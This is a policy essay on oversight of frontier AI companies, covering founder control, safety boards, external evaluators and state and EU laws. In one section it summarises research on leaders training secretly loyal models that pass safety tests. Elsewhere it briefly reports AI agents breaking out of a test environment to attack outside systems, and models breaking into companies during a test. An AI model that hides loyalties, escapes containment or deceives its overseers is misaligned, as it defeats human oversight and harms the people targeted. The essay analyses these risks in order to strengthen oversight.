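On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

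Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.

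A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead. It could afford the direct costs, but customers might move to a rival with a better model.

There is no sign that the decision depended on the board. Amodei announced it in a personal essay, and neither news report mentions a vote. The directors may well have discussed it, but the safety policy didn't require them to. When Anthropic revised the policy in April, it added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

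The policy change in February needed the board's approval, but management proposed it, and nothing public suggests that the directors altered it. Executives appear to have made the important choice both then, when they chose less binding rules, and in November, when they chose a voluntary delay. Both choices fit the theory that Anthropic's leaders want to be free to slow down when they judge it useful, without having to do so when rivals might benefit.

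The delay is good evidence that secure founders can put safety ahead of profit. A chief executive who feared dismissal by investors might not have announced one so soon after a record stock listing. However, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests investors did not think Amodei's decision would hurt them much.

A voluntary delay is weak because management can end it at will. If Anthropic resumes training in January with its security work half finished, it will break no commitment that a director could enforce. The board could still order a longer delay, but four directors would have to vote for it over the objections of the executives who know most about the work.

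### How often a body has said no

The only publicly documented cases of an independent body stopping or delaying a model are the delays that Kolter described at Musk's trial, two of which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested. No such case is documented for Anthropic's board or Trust, or at Google, Meta or xAI. No board, trust or committee at any of these companies is known to have cancelled a model.

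In publicly known cases, executives have acted more often. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Although he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models, he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays an account by Bloomberg, says Amodei found the delay painful. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its researchers had raised safety concerns, and KTVU's account mentions no role for the safety committee.

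| Model | Who raised the concern | Who is known to have acted | Length of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Safety staff | Amodei | Under two weeks |
| Two unnamed OpenAI models, before May 2026 | The safety committee | The safety committee | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers | OpenAI | Not public |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Amodei | Amodei | At least six weeks |

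We can't infer from these cases how often executives ignored a warning, because companies have little reason to publicise such decisions. Vetoes may also have happened in private, and the two at OpenAI would have stayed private without a lawsuit. A committee can also have an effect without refusing anything, because managers who expect it to reject a poorly tested model will test the model properly before asking for approval.

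Even so, the record gives little reason to rely on these bodies as a last line of defence. Apart from the committee's two requests, the known delays happened because a company was willing to act, in two cases on concerns its staff had raised. A founder with firm control can act on such concerns or ignore them. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a committee orders a long delay that management strongly opposes.

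### What METR found in the risk report

A board can only object to a danger it knows about. OpenAI's former directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive much better information, but a dispute about the August 2026 risk report shows that much still depends on how management presents that information.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI sped up its research. The public version put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"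 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that Anthropic's public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

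The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In a separate assessment of Anthropic as of October, most of METR's team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to help from AI, which was also a subjective estimate. So Anthropic's statement was defensible, and there is no evidence that it hid a dangerous model.

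The wording matters because the threshold helps determine whether an external review is mandatory. The policy requires a full external review if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Below the threshold, a review is optional unless the Trust asks for one. Two executives can therefore avoid a mandatory review by settling on an estimate slightly below two, even in good faith.

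The policy entitles the directors and trustees to the underlying report, so they were probably better informed than the public. But they don't run the tests, and they would need a reason to suspect a problem before asking for a second opinion. The reports can also fall behind the research. If research is moving at twice its earlier pace, a six-month gap between reports covers as much progress as a year used to. The policy requires an extra analysis within 30 days when Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but management makes that finding too.

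METR had criticized Anthropic's case before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such reviews are probably the best available substitute for a board with its own scientists. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

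Anthropic still controls much of what METR can publish. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their October review, which covered a different part of the risk report, but removed nothing. They expect different terms in future.

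McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but it applies less to Anthropic's own directors, who could see the evidence without passing it to a rival. Directors who opposed the founders would still need support from others. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 partly because it gave staff no evidence, and confidentiality rules could prevent Anthropic's directors from making their case to the public or to regulators.

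Anthropic has given staff some ways to bypass the two executives. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so many informed readers could notice if it were misleading. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one director. The board receives a summary of such complaints every quarter. If employees trust them, these channels could be more useful to directors than another formal power.

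Companies also choose when to disclose accidents, within the limits of the law. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. It is not public whether Alphabet's directors knew before then.

### Could a founder use the models to gain power?

The danger discussed so far is that a founder might take too many risks with a model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the danger that the leader of an AI company or of a government deliberately uses very capable AI to seize power.

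Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and many have failed because such people refused to help. AI that could do these people's work would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three ways in which this could happen:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- The head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal, so that they pass safety tests but later act for that person, perhaps after an army has started using them.
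- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design.

A founder who controls both the board and the company's internal models would be unusually well placed to try the second or third. The founder could decide who gets access to a model without its usual restrictions and who inspects its training, and could dismiss people who asked questions. Outsiders would get little warning from public models, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

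Anthropic's February 2026 policy addresses part of this danger. For models that can greatly accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It says this will probably require limits on what employees can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation on its own, but it does plan to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by people. That would help, as long as the people under suspicion can't alter the logs or decide who reads them.

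There are reasons to doubt the argument. A coup would require AI far more capable and reliable than today's, because models that make frequent mistakes would probably fail. The company would also need very precise control over its models. Developers still struggle to make models follow ordinary instructions consistently, so they may be unable to give one a hidden loyalty that survives testing and further training. But the progress that makes models safer to use could also make them more obedient to a bad leader, so this obstacle may shrink.

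Competition is probably the best protection for now. If several companies have similar models, governments and rivals can use them to defend against any one founder. Amodei's estimate that American companies are a few months apart supports this. But faster research makes a lead of the same length more valuable. If every company works at twice last year's pace, a rival three months behind is missing progress that would have taken six months last year. A company that kept its latest models to itself could extend its lead.

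Governments also have armies, courts and the power to seize a company's data centres, so an open attempt by a company to take power looks implausible. These powers offer less protection against secret loyalties in AI systems that the government has bought, or against a founder who works with a political leader. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of government as well as heads of companies, so putting the most capable AI under state control would not solve the problem. Some people defend founder control because a founder whom nobody can dismiss may be better able to refuse a government's demands.

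There is no evidence that any founder has tried to use AI in this way. The argument is a forecast, and voting control of a company does not indicate such an intention. The argument's main practical lesson is that a board seat offers little protection against someone with secret access to the models. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing for hidden loyalties, applying rules against misuse to the company's own leaders, and giving several independent groups access to the best models.

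These measures need someone who can insist on them when the founder objects. Anthropic's board could order an audit and OpenAI's safety committee could demand safeguards, but Musk could replace SpaceX's directors before an audit was finished.

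## Outside checks that founders cannot repeal

A founder who controls the board can cancel an audit that the directors ordered, but not one that a statute requires. American state laws and the European Union's AI Act would still apply in full, though they largely let companies decide how strict their own safety rules are. Attorneys general and whistleblowers would also keep much of their power. Stock-exchange rules, investor pressure and lawsuits over a public benefit would help very little.

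### Safety laws in three states and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

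The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York has set up an office called DIGIT to supervise developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's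 *New York RAISE Act*.

Founders cannot avoid these laws by incorporating elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Most leading developers signed it, but xAI accepted only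 the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must publish, report or audit | Maximum penalty | Start | Board structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Public framework and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No rule |
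| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 | No rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | As in New York | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | No rule, but auditors assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority |
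| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk assessments and incident reports to the Commission; outside evaluation under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | No rule in the Act; the code asks for a board committee or independent body to oversee risk |

These laws would not stop founders from abolishing a trust or a safety committee, but they would still apply afterwards. Even the European code, which comes closest to a rule on boards, lets a founder choose the people who oversee the risk.

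### What the laws would do under a controlling founder

The three state laws make it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework and faced no consequences. Today, a large developer breaks California law if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it published.

Texas law protects SpaceX's directors from liability for carelessness, but not for a knowing violation of law. They could lose that protection if they knowingly let the company ignore its framework, although only investors with 3% of the stock could sue them.

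A founder could avoid the problem by weakening the framework, which the laws allow as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic seems to have met that standard when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, because it published both the new policy and a long defence of it. The laws therefore do more to stop companies from abandoning promises quietly than openly.

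Illinois's auditors will face the same limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to report whether a company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. It does not require them to report whether that framework is good enough, so a company with weak rules could pass every year.

The audit should still be hard for a founder to manipulate. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can't make the fee depend on the findings, and it must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving the original. If a framework let a committee halt a release and management overrode the committee, the auditor would have to describe the override as a deviation if it was material.

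The laws also ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's description of its research speedup as "less than two", which METR criticised, would probably be exempt.

The duty to report incidents has a bigger gap. It covers incidents that kill or injure someone, catastrophic risks that come true, and models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but there is no report of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. Unless the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, the company may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually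 cause harm.

According to the same analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois equals only about eight minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be around $6 billion, so that law is much more likely to change a founder's financial calculation. The American fines probably matter more for the publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

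Founders can't repeal any of these laws, but Congress could override the American ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 anyway, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A federal statute would be a more serious threat to state laws, and founders who dislike those laws can lobby for one.

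### Who can enforce a public benefit

No regulator in Delaware enforces a PBC's duty to balance profit against its public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI, which is still private, 2% would cost about $25 billion at the November 2026 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation owns much more than that and could sue, but nine of its eleven directors would be among the defendants.

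The public can't sue because the directors don't owe it this duty. Letting every beneficiary sue would be impractical, because Anthropic's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, so anyone alive could sue, including competitors who wanted to slow the company down. Delaware could have let its attorney general sue for the public, as with charities, but it chose to rely on stockholders.

Outsiders also have little information. A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter requires it to.

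The duty is especially weak against a founder who controls the board. Delaware courts look more closely at deals that personally benefit a controlling stockholder, but releasing a risky model would usually benefit all stockholders alike, so the directors would keep their normal protection. A founder with a majority of the votes and a friendly board can also delete the public benefit from the charter, leaving nothing to enforce.

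### Where attorneys general have power

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI had started as a charity. They have no similar power over Anthropic, Meta, Google or SpaceX. xAI did not need an attorney general's permission to give up its public benefit corporation status, and Anthropic's founders and staff would not need such permission to end the Trust.

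State attorneys general have much broader power over what companies do to the public. Only they can seek the main penalties under the three frontier AI laws, and they can also use ordinary consumer protection law, as states did against Meta. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Such cases work equally well no matter who controls the board, but they are slow and usually begin after the harm has occurred.

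An attorney general can also demand documents, which many other officials cannot. A single member of Congress, for example, can only request them, although a committee could issue a subpoena. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked Anthropic about its models' cybersecurity incidents and requested the logs. In a second letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026), he complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions.

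### Employees who report a danger

A founder who keeps directors poorly informed has to rely on employees not to tell anyone else. SB 53 makes it harder to silence them. A developer can't punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It also can't use a contract to stop them from reporting these things.

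Employees who are dismissed after making a report have strong legal support. If they show that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can protect them while the case is in progress, and an appeal doesn't suspend that protection.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it. At a company with an independent board majority, this could give directors information that the chief executive would rather withhold. At SpaceX, the other directors would still depend on Musk for their seats, so an employee there would do better to go to the authorities.

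The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators dropped contractors from the bill. Other staff may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's protections are similar, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers.

The other gap affects the internal checks directly. The list of people employees can safely report to does not clearly include Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, since they are neither government officials nor the employees' managers. An engineer who warned the trustees about a dangerous model might therefore have less protection than one who warned the attorney general. Legislators could fix this by adding to the list any body with a formal role in the company's safety decisions.

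### Stock exchanges and large investors

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to choose board nominees and set executives' pay. Controlled companies are exempt from these rules, although their audit committees must still be independent. The exemption therefore applies when a founder has the votes to fill the board. Even without the exemption, the rules would do little for safety, because a director can be independent of management and still care only about the share price.

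Another, more useful Nasdaq rule generally bars a listed company from unfairly reducing the voting rights of its existing public stockholders, for example by issuing new shares with extra votes to a founder. This gives founders a strong reason to secure their votes before a listing, as Anthropic's founders did. But the rule doesn't protect the Trust, because the Class T share is not publicly traded.

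Investors can refuse to buy a company's shares, but threatening to do so has done little to change founders' control. In May 2026, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, who runs California's largest public pension fund, sent a *Letter to SpaceX* (2026) on behalf of pension systems with more than $1 trillion. According to the Miami Herald, they objected to Musk's voting control and his veto over his own removal. SpaceX listed the following month with both in place.

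Levine tried again in October, this time with Anthropic. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that he wrote to Dario Amodei asking the company to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to the timing of the listing. Anthropic's shares began trading five weeks later.

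Levine had little leverage. The city's pension funds had only about $7 million at stake in Anthropic, or 0.002% of their $330 billion in assets. Daily Sabah explains that the funds track the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, so they would automatically buy Anthropic's stock once it joined the index. A fund that has to buy the shares can object to a founder's voting power but can't credibly threaten to stay away because of it.

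Investors and safety advocates also want different things. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* argues against multi-class shares at AI companies because they leave ordinary investors with little influence. But a strict rule of one vote per share would abolish the founders' extra votes and also the special classes at Anthropic (Class T) and the OpenAI Foundation (Class N). Investors who want to protect the mission would need to object to the founders' shares specifically.

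### Evaluators with a contract, and evaluators with a right

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's account of its own risks. But METR has access only because Anthropic allows it. A founder who disliked a review could end the arrangement, narrow its scope or redact the most important evidence, and the board's consent wouldn't matter if the founder controlled the board.

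From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to the material they need. Companies can still make them read it on site and forbid copying, but can't refuse to show it. The auditors' job is narrower than METR's because they check compliance rather than judge how dangerous a model is.

New York may combine the two approaches. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. A state-backed evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees. But the RAISE Act gives nobody a general right to test unreleased models, so the centre may still need companies' cooperation for its most important work.

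### Proposals that would bind founders

Several reforms would deal more directly with founders' power. Exchanges could, as a condition of listing, require an expiry date on founders' extra votes. This would work fairly well at Anthropic, because the Trust would keep its four board seats when the founders' Class F share expired. Meta and SpaceX have no such body, so ordinary investors would take over, and few of Meta's ordinary investors voted for the AI and safety proposals in May 2026. But after the expiry, a founder could no longer protect a decision to give up profit for safety. The votes could also expire in the middle of a dispute over a dangerous model, or years after the most important decisions.

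A trust could instead have a veto over every change to the charter. Delaware's default rules protect only the special rights of the trust's own shares, while a veto would also cover mergers, new classes of stock and the removal of the public benefit. But trustees could use it to block a share issue the company urgently needed, or to protect their own mistakes. Fried and Reiter think investors need some way to remove such guardians, and predict that few companies will now choose guardians whom investors can't dismiss. If they are right, a law would probably have to require the veto. The veto would do less damage if it covered only a short list of changes, such as those to the mission, the board and the classes of stock.

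Publishing trust agreements would be much easier. Outsiders have had to piece together the terms of Anthropic's stockholder override from charters and securities filings. A published agreement would let staff, investors and officials see who can overrule the trustees and notice when that changes. The main drawback is that it could show a hostile investor where the structure is weak. Publication also doesn't restrain anyone who is willing to accept the resulting criticism.

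New York might be able to get much of this information without a new law. The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement containing whatever information DIGIT requires, and to renew it when that information materially changes. The only owners the law specifically requires listed companies to disclose are those with an interest of 50% or more. If "interest" means share of ownership, Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta would not count, even though he holds a majority of the votes. DIGIT could arguably ask who elects the directors and who can change that right, although a company might challenge that broad a reading of the law in court.

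Illinois's audits would be stronger if the state licensed the auditors. A developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that missed obvious problems, or assign auditors itself. But few people outside the leading companies understand frontier models well enough to do this work, so strict licensing requirements could leave too few auditors. A regulator with little expertise might also license poor auditors.

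Anything that looks like a licence meets political resistance. The investor David Sacks attacked Dario Amodei's proposals for regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, points out that many industries do well under safety regulation. However, a licensing process that takes months would be a heavy burden for companies that release new models several times a year.

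The strongest proposal is to let the state block a dangerous model. A founder's votes would then not matter, because the company would no longer make the decision. The federal government showed that it can do this on 12 June 2026, when it suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated this power as a risk for investors in the listing to consider.

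The suspension also shows why such a power needs limits. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators objected that the government could restrict a model at any time, without notice and under unpublished requirements. They warned that developers might delay their work and customers might turn to Chinese models. An official could also use the power to punish a company for political reasons, a real concern after the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Published criteria, a short time limit and prompt court review would reduce this danger but would also slow the response in an emergency.

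A ban on release would not cover models that a company uses internally, including those behind the attack on Hugging Face. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering requiring "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This requirement could also cover internal models. But if only the company can operate the switch, a founder who wants to keep the model running can choose not to use it.

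### Matching the checks to the routes

Laws can do little about threats to resign or withhold money, since people are free to leave a company and investors are free not to fund it. But industry-wide rules can make these threats less effective. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued their work with no nonprofit above them. If they moved to another large frontier developer today, the same state laws would apply there, and a government that could block a model at OpenAI could also block it at the new company.

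The table lists the five ways founders can remove or outlast an internal check, and the outside checks that apply to each.

| Route of removal | Best existing outside check | Where it falls short under a controlling founder | Proposal that would help most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholders vote out the directors | Exchange rules against reducing public investors' votes | Founders can secure their votes before the listing | Expiry dates on founder votes, where an independent body remains |
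| The company changes its charter or legal form | Attorneys general, at OpenAI only | Elsewhere, stockholders must sue and will probably lose | Trustee consent to listed changes; published trust agreements |
| Founders, staff or investors threaten to withdraw | State and EU laws that apply to a new employer too | They don't stop the threat or replace lost staff and money | A state power to block a model, wherever its developers work |
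| Founders control a body's members or information | Whistleblower law; Illinois audits from 2028 | Neither affects who sits on the body, and trustees may not learn what employees report | Licensed auditors who also report to the body; wider whistleblower protection |
| Management rewrites the safety policy | State duty to publish changes and reasons; EU oversight | State laws allow a weaker policy if the company is open about it | A state power to block a model under published criteria |

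## What the removal of a check would tell regulators, staff and rival companies

Several of the most useful outside checks don't exist yet, so regulators have to decide how far to rely on companies' own checks in the meantime. If a company builds a strong check, says it wants the check and still loses it, regulators have reason to rely less on voluntary checks at all companies, including those that have had no trouble. Anthropic's Trust is the best test case, because no law required the company to create it. The Trust still elects most of the board, so it has not failed. But the founders and staff may now be able to overrule it, so it makes sense to work out beforehand what overruling it would show.

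### How far one failure should shift a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The claim here is that voluntary checks can hold, meaning that a company that sincerely wants a check can usually keep it once it becomes expensive. The probabilities in this section are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

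Suppose a regulator starts at even odds. A strongly designed check has a 0.2 chance of failing if voluntary checks can hold and a 0.7 chance if they cannot. After such a check fails, the probability that voluntary checks can hold is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%.

A weakly designed check is likely to fail either way. With chances of 0.6 and 0.8, the regulator's belief falls only to

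(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

xAI's benefit status is an example of a weak design. Apparently nobody independent of Musk could object when the company dropped it, so the loss was unsurprising and says little about what a better check could do. The 0.2 for a strong design allows for bad luck. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on its early governance, told TIME that even the best designs sometimes don't work.

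How much the removal of a check reveals depends on what the company wanted as well as on how the company was designed. If the managers never wanted the check, observers would expect its removal and learn nothing from it. Anthropic at least said that it wanted one. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust as something the company had been developing since it began.

The strength of the Trust's design is less clear. Outside lawyers had looked for ways around it, and the charter protected the Trust's board majority. But when investors and customers asked in November 2023 whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. One of his reasons was that even directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to stockholders, which would probably stop them from doing anything so drastic. That reassured investors, but it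 also meant the check was weaker. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was possible there, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

The Trust probably falls between the two examples. If its chances of failure are 0.4 and 0.75, halfway between theirs, its loss would reduce the regulator's belief to about 35%.

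### When a failure means less, and when survival does

A company may remove a check because the people in charge of it misused it. OpenAI's directors prepared poorly in 2023, and the Ben & Jerry's directors started a dispute they could not win. If misuse raises a strong check's chance of failing from 0.2 to 0.4 even where voluntary checks can hold, its failure lowers the belief that such checks can hold to 36% rather than 22%. However, a regulator shouldn't give this excuse too much weight. If part-time directors with little support are likely to misuse their powers, that is a reason not to depend on them.

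The failure may also have depended on Altman himself. OpenAI's staff might not have threatened to quit over the firing of a less popular chief executive, though this can't be tested directly. A second failure elsewhere would make this explanation less plausible. If two strong checks failed independently, the belief would fall to about 8%. But the leading AI companies are far from independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the two companies compete for the same researchers, and Paul Christiano has helped oversee both. A second failure would therefore lower the belief by less than that. However, if the cause was something all these companies share, such as researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, even the first failure suggests that the other companies' checks could fail too.

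Losing a check also doesn't necessarily make a company less careful. In its discussion of the S-1, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would mostly slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, with the founders' control secure, Amodei delayed the next model by six weeks on his own initiative. The delay was short, but it shows that a founder can be more cautious than the company's filings suggest. The probabilities above apply only to whether a check can hold, not to whether a company will behave safely.

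Survival can be even harder to interpret. Under the same illustrative figures, if a strong check survives a serious conflict, the belief that voluntary checks can hold rises from 50% to 73% (0.8 / 1.1). But suppose there is only a one in ten chance that such a conflict has occurred, and that a check always survives without one. The check then survives with probability 0.98 if voluntary checks can hold and 0.93 if they cannot, so its survival raises the belief to just 51%. The Trust is close to the second case, since there is no public sign that it has ever opposed the founders on anything important.

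### What regulators and rivals might conclude

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board convinced that self-regulation would be unenforceable "even with the best of intentions", as they wrote in an article quoted by TIME. They have direct experience of the pressure on such a board. But they also lost the fight, and blaming self-regulation is more comfortable for them than blaming their own preparation. The weakness of self-regulation and their lack of preparation probably each explain part of the loss.

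Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, holds a similar view that doesn't depend on any failure. He told TIME that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI and that such structures were "extremely illegitimate". On this view, even trustees with a perfect record would still be a few private individuals making decisions for everyone else.

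Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology, so guardians inside companies could be valuable. But they advise regulators not to count on most companies to install any. Few companies will accept guardians whom investors can't remove, and removable guardians are less able to protect the public. The compulsory safety committee that Fan and Nguyen propose would deal with companies' reluctance, but a founder with enough votes could still choose its members.

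A regulator may not need to settle the argument about probabilities. Being 73% confident that voluntary checks will hold still leaves a 27% chance that they won't, which is a lot if the possible harm is a catastrophe. Evidence from companies matters more for how strict outside rules should be, and how soon they are needed, than for whether to have any.

Rival companies might conclude from a removal that such checks are more trouble than they are worth. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave their new companies independent guardians after leaving OpenAI. In the same article, Fried says that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. That is probably too long to wait. thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves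 itself, so the most important decisions could come long before then.

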